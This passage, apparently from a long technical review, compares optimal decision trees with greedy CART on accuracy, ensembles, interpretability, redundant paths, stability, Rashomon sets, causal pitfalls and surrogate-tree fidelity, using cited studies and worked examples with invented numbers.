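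In van der Linden and colleagues' tests on three large datasets, described in the previous section, the gap between optimal trees and CART did not close as the samples grew when both methods were limited to depth 3. Beyond a certain point, extra data did not help CART because it kept choosing the same features and thresholds. Even on synthetic data generated by a depth-3 tree, depth-limited CART leveled off at 98% accuracy, while the optimal trees reached 100%.

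Without the depth limit, CART kept improving as the training data increased and could overtake the optimal trees, but it did so by growing larger trees, eventually with tens of thousands of nodes. On Electricity, one of the three datasets, the two methods were about equally accurate with 10,000 training cases, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had more than a hundred.

More data therefore sharpens the trade-off between the methods. A large dataset can support a deep tree, which CART can grow quickly and an exact program often cannot. But if the tree must stay small enough to read, more data does not make up for greedy splits.

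### Forests and boosted trees

Many practical systems use an ensemble, which combines the predictions of many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the cases, considers only some of the features at each split, and combines the trees' predictions by vote. Boosting adds trees one at a time, training each with emphasis on the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

Dunn observed in his thesis that classical single trees are typically not competitive with these ensembles, and he named greedy training as a key limitation. Optimal search removes this limitation, but it adds only a point or two of accuracy at equal size, and nothing on average over a CART tree that is free to grow. Most of an ensemble's advantage must therefore come from combining trees.

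*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a recent picture of how large that advantage is. It includes results on 11 datasets for CART, random forests and GRANDE, an ensemble whose trees learn by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and four of the datasets show the range:

| Dataset | CART | Random forest | GRANDE |
|---|---|---|---|
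| Cylinder bands | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.813 |
| Bioresponse | 0.721 | 0.799 | 0.789 |
| Wilt | 0.888 | 0.887 | 0.933 |
| Climate simulation crashes | 0.705 | 0.558 | 0.758 |

GRANDE beat CART on all 11 datasets, by about 0.06 on average. The random forest beat CART on seven and lost on four, though on Wilt the difference was only 0.001. A well-tuned ensemble is usually the better choice when only accuracy matters. None of the single trees was an optimal tree, so these results compare ensembles with OCT only indirectly. Still, a gain of one or two points from better search would probably not close GRANDE's lead over CART.

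*Boosting Revisited* (2025) tested optimal trees in ensembles by replacing the CART trees in several boosting methods with optimal trees of the same maximum depth. Accuracy was often higher with optimal trees while the ensemble contained only a few trees, but by the end it was often lower than with CART. This disadvantage was most consistent in methods that recalculate every tree's weight after each round, where it appeared at all depths and on nearly all datasets.

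The paper's suggested explanation is that optimal trees resemble one another too closely. An ensemble works best when its trees make different mistakes, because the others can then outvote a tree that is wrong. Greedy trees are individually weaker but more varied, and over many rounds the variety seems to matter more.

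## What makes a tree readable

An ensemble usually predicts better than any single tree, so the case for a small tree depends on people being able to read it. Dunn attributes the wide use of decision trees largely to their interpretability. Breiman, one of CART's inventors, gave trees an A+ for it.

### The claim and its premises

Bertsimas and Zhuo (2020), in *Develop More Accurate Machine Learning Models with MIP*, a presentation from the company that develops the OCT software, repeat Breiman's grade and put the claim in one sentence: "We can follow each path and describe exactly why a decision is made." They illustrate it with a model that predicts a patient's risk of death. A black box gives a 30-year-old man a risk of 26% and no explanation. A small tree gives him the same risk:

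| Age | Sex | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Either | 5% |
| 25 or over | Male | 26% |
| 25 or over | Female | 23% |

The tree's explanation is that he is over 25 and male. His diabetes and his blood tests play no part. For this to count as a readable model, four things have to be true:

- A person can follow a case's path through the tree.
- The tests on the path are the reason for the prediction.
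- A person can grasp the whole tree if it is small.
- The features mean something to the reader.

Even in this tiny tree, a path may include tests that don't affect the decision. If the hospital monitors everyone whose risk is above 20%, it will monitor this man because of his age alone, since a woman of 30 would be monitored too.

Real trees are larger. The loan tree that Bertsimas and Zhuo show next to their claim has 23 splits and 24 leaves, so its longest path has at least five tests. Its nine features have names like "PercentTradesNeverDelq", which a loan officer may understand but an applicant probably will not. The root tests "ExternalRiskEstimate", which, judging by its name, is a score that someone else calculated. If so, a rejected applicant who asks why may learn only that they scored poorly on another model.

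### What user studies have found

People can follow a tree more easily than a neural network. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants worked through five problems with each of three aids: a tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network. They rated the tree as more usable and interpretable than the network, and they finished faster with it. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The study was small (its statistics imply 15 participants). Hardly anyone can trace a neural network by hand, so the comparison is little help in judging how large a tree people can follow.

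Whether a tree is easier to use than written text can depend on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports an online study in which 231 participants had to predict what a computer-controlled agent would do. Overall, they predicted better with a tree than with a written description, but those with little experience of computer science did better with one version of the text.

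*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, reports similar reactions to a tree with only two features and two layers. One participant thought trees "the most logical" form of explanation, while another said the tree was "more like a program". A third expected trees to be harder to explain to family members than ordinary language. Someone looking at house prices cared more about following one path than understanding the whole model, and wanted the tree to mark only the position of their own house.

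Some studies avoid the problem of inexperienced readers by choosing participants who already know trees. The user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) assumed some familiarity with decision trees, according to its instructions to participants. Results from such a group may not apply to patients or loan applicants.

Experience may also explain a disagreement between two 2011 studies summarized in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022). Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 100 computer science students to compare pairs of models, and the students found trees more comprehensible than rules. Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested business students who had never used trees, if-then rules or decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outcomes. The researchers concluded that the tables were the easiest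 to interpret.

The best evidence on size comes from Rok Piltaver and colleagues, who in 2016 published a survey with 98 questions and 69 respondents. The tasks included classifying cases with a tree, explaining a classification and checking statements against the tree. According to Souza and colleagues, the most important influence was the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question. This supports limiting depth, but it also suggests that the depth of the leaves that common cases reach matters. In the cardiac tree from the first section, without its drug test, 133 of the 168 patients reach a leaf after one test and the other 35 after two, an average of 1.2. Another tree with two splits might send most patients through both. The two trees would score the same under OCT's objective if they made the same number of mistakes.

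None of these studies compared optimal trees with greedy ones. A reader cannot tell from a printed tree how a computer chose the splits, so any difference in readability would have to come from the tree's size, its shape or the features it tests.

### Tests that the prediction does not need

A path always guarantees its prediction, because every case that passes the same tests ends up in the same leaf. But some of the tests may be unnecessary. Without its drug test, the cardiac tree has three leaves:

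| Initial rhythm | Defibrillation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fibrillation or tachycardia | Improved | Revived |
| Fibrillation or tachycardia | No change or worse | Not revived |
| Any other | Not tested | Not revived |

The tree predicts "not revived" for every patient whom defibrillation did not help, so heart rhythm is irrelevant to the prediction for these patients. But if such a patient has tachycardia, the path includes both the fast rhythm and the failed defibrillation, and both look like reasons for the prediction. A reader might even take tachycardia for a bad sign, although in these data paramedics were far more likely to revive patients with a fast abnormal rhythm.

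Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if at least one of its tests can be dropped and the rest still guarantee the prediction. A program checks a test by dropping it and looking for a path to a different prediction that the remaining tests don't rule out. In the cardiac tree, the only path to "revived" requires successful defibrillation. A failed defibrillation rules out that path on its own, so the rhythm test is unnecessary. Without the defibrillation test, a patient with a fast rhythm could still reach "revived", so that test has to stay.

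Changing the order of the tests doesn't solve the problem. If the tree tested defibrillation first, a patient with a slow rhythm whom defibrillation had helped would be classified as "not revived", and the path would include the irrelevant improvement. The rule needs two splits, and whichever comes first, one of the three paths includes an unnecessary test. The same is true of all four optimal trees for the six cases in the second section.

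The excess can be much larger. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove this with a simple rule that works like an alarm that should sound if any of m warning signs is present. The tree can test the signs in any order and stops at the first one it finds, so it forms a long chain. A case that shows only the last sign tested goes through all m tests, although that sign alone is enough to set off the alarm. With ten signs, nine of the ten tests on this path are unnecessary. Every tree that follows the rule without mistakes, including the smallest, has such a path.

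Redundant paths are also common in trees trained on real data. For their 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues trained trees with the OCT software, at a maximum depth of 6, and with ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), an older greedy program. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the OCT trees were redundant, compared with 46.9% for ITI. The figures varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | OCT paths | Redundant | ITI paths | Redundant |
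|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 22 | 86% | 29 | 65% |
| Mushroom | 20 | 80% | 12 | 50% |
| Heart disease (heart-c) | 22 | 36% | 8 | 87% |
| Adult | 42 | 33% | 255 | 75% |
| Pen digits | 61 | 0% | 469 | 25% |

OCT's lower average is weak evidence that joint optimization reduces redundancy, because ITI's trees were usually much deeper. On eight of the 30 datasets in the published table, ITI's tree was no deeper than OCT's. ITI had the larger share of redundant paths on four, and OCT on the other four.

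Trees that are proven optimal can have redundant paths too. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues examined published trees from GOSDT and similar exact programs and found that between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these paths tested five features when two were enough.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. This conclusion seems too strong for small trees. In the OCT trees, among paths with unnecessary features, the average share of those features ranged from 17% to 45% across datasets, which usually means one or two features out of at most six. A path with an extra test is still correct, and a reader can check it. The conclusion is more plausible for deep trees, because the unnecessary tests can greatly outnumber the useful ones. In a greedy tree of depth 48 trained on thyroid data,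 a path of 40 tests could be reduced to five or six features.

They also report that redundant paths covered 20.1% of all possible combinations of feature values in the OCT trees, and 89% for the car evaluation dataset. These figures do not measure how many real cases are affected. In the three-leaf cardiac tree, the redundant path covers one of the four possible combinations of answers but only 10 of the 168 patients.

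Software took an average of 0.06 seconds per OCT tree to remove the unnecessary tests, while training took 70 seconds. A hospital could therefore print a shortened reason next to each prediction. However, Huang and Marques-Silva point out in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets* that running an extra program is impractical where time or power is limited.

A path may also have many shortened reasons. In a greedy tree for the coil2000 dataset, one path of ten tests had 39 minimal reasons, each with two to four features. Each reason guarantees the prediction, but would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. Someone who sees only one reason might wrongly conclude that the prediction would change if that reason no longer held.

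### Using fewer features on each path

Several tests of the same feature are easier to remember than tests of different features. For example, "aged at least 40" and "aged under 60" combine into "aged 40 to 59". Souza and colleagues therefore propose measuring explanation size, the number of different features tested on a path. Explanation size does not account for redundant features. For example, the path for a failed defibrillation has an explanation size of two, although one feature is enough.

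They give an example from Sensorless, a dataset for diagnosing electric drives, whose features have labels such as D9 and D11. CART and their own method produced trees of the same size. To reach the largest leaf for one class, a case had to satisfy these conditions:

| Method | Conditions |
|---|---|
| CART | D11 from −0.11 to 0.07, D9 above −0.01, and D10 at most 0.03 |
| Souza and colleagues | D11 from −0.01 to 0.03 |

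Each leaf covered about 11,500 training cases, but the second path used one feature instead of three.

One greedy method works like CART but favors features that the path already uses. It multiplies the Gini impurity of a split on one of those features by 0.97 before comparing it with other splits. If a new feature would give an impurity of 0.200 and a feature already on the path would give 0.205, the second score becomes 0.199, so the method reuses the old feature. On 20 datasets, with a maximum depth of 6, this reduced the average explanation size from 3.97 features to 2.93. Average accuracy was 82.3%, against 82.2% for CART.

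A greedy method can produce shorter reasons with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary OCT doesn't favor reusing features in this way, because it penalizes every split equally, whether or not the path already uses the feature. Souza and colleagues also prove that for some datasets no tree has both the smallest possible depth and the smallest possible explanation size, so making a tree as shallow as possible can make its reasons longer.

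### When the tests mean little to the reader

OCT-H allows a split to combine several features, which can improve accuracy but makes each test harder to read. Here are two ways to split intensive-care patients, with invented numbers:

Single feature: age < 65

Five features: 0.35 × age + 0.25 × urea + 0.15 × temperature − 0.15 × sodium − 0.10 × blood pressure < 0.22

The five-feature split rescales each feature so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If ages range from 18 to 98, a 70-year-old has an age value of 0.65. Suppose this patient's other rescaled values are 0.30 for urea, 0.40 for temperature, 0.50 for sodium and 0.60 for blood pressure. The weighted sum is 0.2275, just above the threshold, so the patient goes right.

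The single-feature split also sends this patient right, simply because the patient is at least 65. In the five-feature split, no single value is the reason. The patient would have gone left at age 68, or with a slightly higher sodium level. The age limit also changes from patient to patient. It is about 68 for this one, but about 57 for someone who differs only in having a urea value of 0.50.

Doctors are used to scores that add up several risk factors, so a split like this can be readable. But a tree of depth 2 can have three such splits, each with its own weights, and a tree of depth 4 can have fifteen. Occasionally, a combined split makes a tree clearer, when the combination has a meaning of its own, such as whether a person's debts exceed their savings. For the six cases in the second section, the question "is x₂ greater than x₁?" replaces two splits with one comparison.

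In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) give up much more readability for accuracy. They train their trees by gradient descent and make the splits soft, so the trees are not OCTs. A soft split sends part of a case each way, so every case reaches every leaf to some degree. Each leaf has its own weighted sum of the features, and the prediction is a mixture of all these sums. Some of the trees have hyperplane splits. Others, intended for images, have convolutional splits, which slide a small filter across the image to detect a pattern and then take a weighted sum of the results.

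Their best models compare with CART as follows:

| Dataset | CART | Hyperplane splits | Convolutional splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records) | 67.4 | 74.0 | Not applicable |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 86.0 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 80.0 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| Celeb-A (men's and women's faces) | 85.2 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 30.5 | 53.3 | 68.6 |

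The figures are percentages of correct predictions, except for MIMIC-IV, where they are the chance, in percent, that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

On MIMIC-IV the hyperplane tree gained almost seven points over CART, and a doctor would recognize its 14 features. Bertsimas and colleagues describe each split by the few features with the largest weights. For example, one split sends patients with high temperature and bilirubin mostly one way, and patients with high sodium and potassium mostly the other. This summary is useful, but the remaining features also affect the result.

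With images, even a single-feature split means little. A reader can easily check whether one pixel of a scanned digit is darker than a threshold, but learns almost nothing about why the digit is a 3. Combining pixels improves accuracy but requires far more numbers. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a hyperplane tree of depth 6, with 63 splits, has about 49,000 weights and thresholds, not counting those in the leaves. Bertsimas and colleagues display the weights of each split as a picture. The pictures near the root show only a rough ring, while those deeper in the tree have more structure.

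Some convolutional splits are easier to interpret. In a tree of depth 5 for Celeb-A, one split gives most weight to the eyes and the area between them, and it sends 83% of the women and 30% of the men to the right. However, the researchers selected this split and five others from 31 because their weights formed meaningful shapes, so it is weak evidence that a person could understand the whole tree. For CIFAR-10, they found a split that seems to depend on whether an image has a blue background or a blue object, which may help separate animals from vehicles.

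Soft splits also make it harder to identify a path at all, so Bertsimas and colleagues added a penalty for spreading a case over many leaves. In a CIFAR-10 tree with 16 leaves, the share of images with at least half their weight in just five leaves rose from 10% to 85% with the penalty, and accuracy rose slightly. In a tree with 256 leaves, the penalty also concentrated the weight, but accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.1%. The researchers acknowledge that their trees are harder to interpret than traditional ones but consider them more interpretable than deep neural networks.

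Text can cause the same difficulty without any combined splits. Programs often convert a document into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers arranged so that documents with similar meanings have similar lists. An ordinary OCT can use these numbers as features, with tests such as "is number 217 below 0.03?", but number 217 usually has no meaning that anyone can state. A reader can easily trace a path through a small tree of such tests and still not know what about the document led to the prediction. A feature such as "mentions a refund" would make the tree informative, provided that it also predicts well.

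### Where optimality makes a difference

Optimal search helps most with size, since an optimal tree can usually match the accuracy of a larger greedy one. If Piltaver and colleagues' findings apply here, the smaller trees should be easier to use, particularly when they are also shallower. But if people keep the depth the same to gain accuracy instead, the optimal tree may be no easier to read than the greedy one.

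The other parts of the interpretability claim do not depend on optimality. A person follows a path the same way whichever algorithm chose the splits. Even provably optimal trees can contain unnecessary tests, and for some rules no accurate tree can avoid them. A solver also cannot make a feature meaningful, because people choose the features before training starts. To reduce errors, OCT-H can even combine meaningful measurements into a sum that is hard to interpret.

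## Whether the splits reveal structure in the data

A person who reads a small tree learns how the model makes its predictions, but needs more evidence to draw conclusions about the world from it. The cardiac tree from the first section tests heart rhythm at the root and ignores age and sex. Before concluding that rhythm matters to survival and that age and sex do not, one would want to know at least whether the algorithm can find the true splits when they exist, and whether another sample of patients would lead to the same tree.

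### Recovering a known tree

Nobody knows the true splits behind real data, so researchers label synthetic data with a randomly generated tree, train a new tree on that data, and compare the two trees.

Bertsimas and Dunn ran such tests in 2017. With 100 training cases and a true tree of depth 3, OCT classified 96.0% of new cases correctly and CART 95.4%. Despite the similar accuracy, CART's trees were usually deeper than the true tree, with an average depth of 4.5. OCT's trees could not be deeper than the true tree because their depth limit was set to 3.

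Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a tree has the right splits, so Van der Linden and colleagues measured the splits directly in their own synthetic tests. The true discovery rate is the share of the true tree's splits that also appear in the learned tree. The false discovery rate is the share of the learned tree's splits that do not appear in the true tree. If the true tree has seven splits and the learned tree has nine, six of which match, the true discovery rate is 6/7, or about 86%, and the false discovery rate is 3/9, or about 33%.

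The optimal trees' advantage over CART grew as the problems became harder for a greedy method. When the researchers increased the number of features from two to eight, CART's false discovery rate rose, its trees became larger and its accuracy fell, while the optimal trees stayed as accurate as before. CART could not recover a tree of depth 3 even with a depth limit of 4, however many cases it had.

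An earlier version of the study also varied the size of the true tree, with 50 training cases per leaf. As the true tree grew, CART's true discovery rate fell and its false discovery rate rose faster than those of the optimal trees. Yet both methods returned trees with about the right number of leaves, so a greedy tree can be the right size and still contain many wrong splits.

The results were less clear when the researchers added random noise to the feature values: both methods had mostly similar discovery rates until the noise became strong. In the earlier version, which used half as many repetitions, the optimal trees had a lower false discovery rate at every noise level. CART without a depth limit recovered more of the true splits under strong noise in that version, but only because its trees were so large. This did not make it more accurate, so a high true discovery rate means little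 unless the false discovery rate is also low.

These tests also made recovery easier than it would be in practice. Each feature had only ten possible thresholds, and the true tree used the same ones, so an exact match was possible. Most importantly, a tree generated the labels. If the true boundary between two classes is diagonal, a tree that splits on one feature at a time has no true splits to find.

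### How two extra cases can change the root

A learning method is unstable if a small change in the training data can lead to a very different model. Trees are unstable when two splits are almost equally good, which often happens when two features carry similar information. Take 100 tumors, with invented numbers:

| Perimeter | Area | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 37 | 4 |
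| Large | Small | 3 | 2 |
| Small | Large | 2 | 2 |
| Small | Small | 4 | 46 |

Perimeter and area agree for 91 of the tumors. Predicting from perimeter alone misclassifies 12 tumors, and from area alone 13. Testing both still misclassifies 12, so with α = 0.1 OCT returns a single split on perimeter.

Adding two malignant tumors with a small perimeter and a large area changes the optimal tree's split from perimeter to area. Splitting on perimeter misclassifies both, for a total of 14 mistakes, while splitting on area still gives 13. Testing both features would correct only one more mistake, too little to justify the penalty. CART would make the same switch, because the perimeter split has the lower Gini impurity before the tumors are added and the area split has the lower impurity afterward.

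The two trees agree on 91 of the original 100 tumors, so someone who only needs predictions would hardly notice the difference. Someone who reads the first tree would conclude that perimeter matters and area doesn't, then conclude the reverse from the second. Both conclusions are wrong. The first tree omits area because perimeter already supplies nearly all of the information in area.

In a larger tree, a different root test may also change the best tests below it, because it sends different cases down each side. Joint optimization does not prevent this, since each tree in the example is optimal for its own sample.

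Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, recorded which features appeared at the root when they trained many CART trees on random samples of the same medical data. Four of their six datasets show the range:

| Dataset | Patients | Most common root | Second most common root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | 35,954 | Level of consciousness (100%) | None |
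| Heart-valve replacement | 2,148 | Conduction defect (63%) | Valve type (14%) |
| Sarcoma, a rare cancer | 930 | Tumor grade (47%) | Chemotherapy (25%) |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Worst perimeter (39%) | Mean concave points (22%) |

A doctor could be fairly confident that another sample of spleen injuries would give the same root. For breast cancer, no feature was at the root even half the time. That dataset is small and describes cell nuclei by their radius, perimeter and area, which all measure size. These figures are for greedy trees. Bertsimas and Digalakis write that optimal trees are more stable but still unstable.

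### Choosing a more stable tree

Instability becomes a practical problem when a hospital collects more data and retrains its model, because doctors who have learned to trust one tree may receive another with different splits. Bertsimas and Digalakis add that a model that changes greatly after a slight change in the data "cannot provide trustworthy knowledge concerning the underlying problem".

To choose trees that change less, they first needed a way to measure how far apart two trees are. They describe each path by the range of values it allows for every feature and the class it predicts. With all features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between paths p and q is

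d(p, q) = ½ Σ_j (|u_jp − u_jq| + |l_jp − l_jq|) + λ · [1 if the classes differ],

where u and l are the upper and lower limits for feature j, and λ sets how much a different class counts. Categorical features have a similar term. A program then pairs the paths of the two trees so that the total distance is as small as possible. If one tree has more paths, each path left over adds an amount that depends on how much of the feature ranges it covers.

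Suppose one tree calls a tumor benign if its rescaled perimeter is below 0.4, and another uses a threshold of 0.5. The paths for smaller perimeters differ by 0.05, and so do the paths for larger ones, so the total distance between the trees is 0.1. If the second tree instead tests whether the area is below 0.4, the distance is 1.0. Because the measure compares the trees' structure, two trees can be far apart even if they make nearly the same predictions.

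Bertsimas and Digalakis express the distance between trees as a percentage of an upper limit for trees of a given depth. They trained a tree on half of the sarcoma data, choosing its settings by ordinary cross-validation, and then retrained it on all of the data. The depth fell from 4 to 2, the number of features fell from five to two, and the distance between the two trees was 11.21%. That is a large change, since when the researchers moved thresholds by half their range on average, the trees were only about 12.5% apart. With their own method, the old and new trees used the same features, one threshold moved by about 7% of its range, and the distance was 0.18%.

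Their method trains one collection of trees on part of the data and a second on all of it, using random samples and many size limits. For each tree in the second collection, it calculates the average distance to the trees in the first and the accuracy on held-out cases. It discards a tree if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. On average about five trees remained, and never more than nine, so a person could compare them by hand.

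The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient with the outcome than to one without it. Averaged over the six datasets, the most accurate and the most stable of the remaining trees compared as follows:

| | Most accurate | Most stable |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.763 |
| Average distance from earlier trees | 4.06% | 2.51% |
| Nodes | 55.9 | 43.5 |

The distance was 38% lower, and the AUC was 4.6% lower. The true drop in AUC may be smaller, because the researchers appear to have picked the most accurate tree by the same held-out scores they report, which would inflate its AUC. On three of the datasets, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than a CART tree chosen by cross-validation.

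The trees in these experiments came from CART, but the method works with any algorithm that produces trees, including OCT. It makes a reader's conclusions depend less on which sample was drawn, but it does not determine which of two similar features matters. An algorithm that always chose perimeter for the 100 tumors would be perfectly stable, but its tree would not show that area predicts almost as well.

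### Many trees that are nearly as good

The film *Rashomon* (1950) presents four contradictory accounts of the same killing. In 2001, Breiman borrowed the title to describe data that many different models fit about equally well. A Rashomon set contains every tree T whose objective is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best:

objective of T ≤ (1 + ε) × objective of the best tree.

For the original 100 tumors, the split on perimeter has an objective of 12/46 + 0.1, or about 0.361. The split on area has 13/46 + 0.1, or about 0.383, which is 6% higher. With a tolerance of 5%, the set contains only the perimeter tree, and with 10% it contains both.

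With real data the sets can be enormous. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) were the first to list them completely for trees of limited size, in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. Their program, TreeFARMS, is based on GOSDT, but it discards a partial tree only if it cannot lead to a tree within the tolerance.

On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, the program found about 100 million trees within 10% of the best. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict who will reoffend, it found about a trillion within 15%, using a smaller penalty per leaf. When Xin and colleagues used methods that retrain on random samples of Monk2, they found only about 20,000 distinct trees. Most of the trees from all the sampling methods they tried were not good enough to belong to the set of near-best trees.

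These counts depend heavily on the tolerance and the penalty. They also overstate the number of different explanations, because two trees can express the same rule with their tests in a different order. For example, the four tied trees for the six cases in the second section express only two rules. But even a small fraction of a trillion trees is far more than anyone could read.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lists the trees in a Rashomon set from best to worst, so a user can stop after the first hundred. The program is also up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS.

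A Rashomon set helps to explain instability, because it can change much less than its best member. Xin and colleagues removed 1% of the cases from a dataset about restaurant coupons. Trees that had done well on the full data usually still did well, although the best tree could be a different one. They also proved a limit on how far the winner can move. If one removes a share r of the cases, the new best tree must already have been in the old set for any tolerance of at least

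ε = 2r / (old best objective).

The new tree may look completely different, but with r = 1% and an objective of 0.2, its objective on the full data is at most 10% worse than the best.

Listing all the good trees also shows more reliably which features matter, because one can calculate a feature's importance in each tree and report the lowest and highest values. For the tumors, one tree uses only perimeter and the other doesn't use it at all, so its range is very wide. In data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, Xin and colleagues found that two features recording how often people went to bars were the most important in all the good trees. For COMPAS, features based on earlier offenses were very important in some of the good trees.

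Another approach is to leave a feature out and see how much worse the best trees become. This test can also be misleading when features are related. Without perimeter, the best tree for the tumors makes 13 mistakes instead of 12, and without area it still makes 12. Each feature looks almost useless when removed alone, but removing both raises the number of mistakes to 46.

Arslan and colleagues used a test of this kind to rank features by how much leaving each one out affected the single best tree, then compared the result with a ranking based on the best 10,000 trees. The five most important features were nearly the same on 19 of 29 datasets, but the full rankings agreed closely on only five. When they used the best 100 trees instead of one, the top five features nearly matched on 26 datasets and the full rankings agreed closely on 17. The best tree is therefore often a fair guide to the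 few strongest features but a poor guide to the rest. Even this result required refitting the tree without each feature, which provides more information than the splits of one tree.

A single tree is evidence that its tests are enough to predict the outcome with a certain error. It isn't evidence that the data require those tests, or that the features it leaves out are irrelevant. A hospital may be able to take advantage of this by choosing a tree that uses cheaper measurements and is almost as accurate. Xin and colleagues suggest that users might also choose a tree that agrees with their hypotheses about causes. That may make the tree easier to accept, but the agreement isn't evidence for the hypotheses, because with millions of good trees to choose from, users with many different hypotheses could each find a tree that fits their own.

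### Why a split does not show a cause

A feature could appear at the root of every good tree in every sample and still have no effect on the outcome. A tree learns which features are associated with the outcome, and a feature can be associated with it because a third variable influences both.

Chemotherapy was at the root of a quarter of the sarcoma trees. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients and wants to predict whose cancer will return. The numbers here are invented, and the severity of the tumor is the only other thing that affects the risk:

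| Tumor | Chemotherapy | Patients | Cancer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| Severe | No | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Mild | Yes | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Mild | No | 80 | 16 (20%) |

Chemotherapy lowers the risk of the cancer returning for both kinds of tumor. But doctors give it mostly to patients with severe tumors, so the cancer returned in 54 of the 100 patients who had chemotherapy and in 32 of the 100 who did not.

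If the records omit severity, the best single split is on chemotherapy. It reduces the mistakes from 86 to 78 by predicting that the cancer will return in everyone who had the treatment. A reader who took the split for a cause would conclude that chemotherapy is harmful. If the records include severity, the best tree splits on severity instead and makes 50 mistakes. It leaves out chemotherapy because the treatment does not change the majority outcome in either severity group. A reader might conclude that chemotherapy has no effect, although it halves the risk for patients with mild tumors.

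Both trees are optimal for the features available, and both predict more accurately than always guessing the most common outcome. They are misleading only when used to choose a treatment. The same caution applies to the heart-valve data, where many trees split on the type of valve. One type may lead to more pacemakers, or surgeons may choose that type for patients who were already more likely to need one. To tell which, researchers would need a randomized trial or reliable data on whatever influenced both the surgeons' choice and the outcome.

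## Fitting a tree to another model's decisions

Some researchers explain a complex model by running it on many inputs, training a small tree to predict its outputs, and reading the tree. They can do this because anyone with access to a model can change an input, run it again and record the new output, whereas a hospital cannot find out how its patients would have done with a different treatment.

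A surrogate tree is a classification tree trained on the outputs of another model, called the target model, to explain that model. If a bank uses a neural network to decide which loans to approve, the surrogate tree predicts the network's decision, even when that decision is a mistake. An ordinary classification tree might instead predict whether the borrower will repay the loan.

### The procedure

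For the bank, the steps would be:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as 10,000 past applications.
2. Run the network on each application and record whether it approves or rejects. Ignore whether the borrower repaid.
3. Fit a small tree to the applications, with the network's decisions as the labels.
4. Run the tree and the network on applications that played no part in the fitting, and count how often they agree.
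5. If they agree often enough, read the tree as a summary of the network.

The bank still uses the network to make its decisions. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) describe an arrangement in which the complex model classifies the cases and the tree only supplies the explanations.

Fidelity is the share of cases in step 4 on which the two models agree. For a target f, a tree T and n fresh inputs,

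fidelity = (number of inputs x with T(x) = f(x)) / n.

A surrogate tree's fidelity measures how often it agrees with the model it imitates, while its accuracy measures how often it agrees with the true labels, so the two can differ.

### How to read a fidelity figure

High fidelity can be easy to achieve. Suppose a fraud-detection network outputs "no" for 970 of 1,000 new payments and "yes" for the other 30. A tree with no splits that always predicts "no" has a fidelity of 97%, but it doesn't show when the network outputs "yes". The baseline for any surrogate's fidelity is therefore the share of the target's most common output.

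Now suppose a tree with a few splits finds 15 of the 30 payments that the network flagged, and also predicts "yes" for five that the network passed. It disagrees with the network on 20 payments, so its fidelity is 98%. The share of the baseline's disagreements that it removes is

(fidelity − baseline)/(1 − baseline) = (0.98 − 0.97)/(1 − 0.97) = 1/3.

Another option is the F1 score from the second section, with the target's outputs in place of the true labels. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* measures fidelity this way for tasks with two classes. Here the score is 2 × 15/(2 × 15 + 5 + 15) = 0.6, while the tree that always predicts "no" scores 0.

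Fidelity also limits the gap between the surrogate's accuracy and the target's, which is at most 1 − fidelity when all three are measured on the same cases. Suppose the target is 90% accurate and fidelity is 95%. Out of 100 cases, the tree disagrees with the target on five. If the target is right on all five, the tree is wrong on them and its accuracy is 85%. If the target is wrong on all five and the tree is right, the tree's accuracy is 95%.

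That range can extend below the accuracy of a simple model trained directly on the true labels. If the simple model is 87% accurate, the network's advantage over it is three points, and a surrogate with 95% fidelity could still be less accurate than the simple model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found cases like this with networks that predict numbers, where several surrogates matched a network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

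### Global and local surrogates

A tree fitted across the target's whole range of inputs is a global surrogate. A local surrogate imitates the target only around one case, such as a rejected application.

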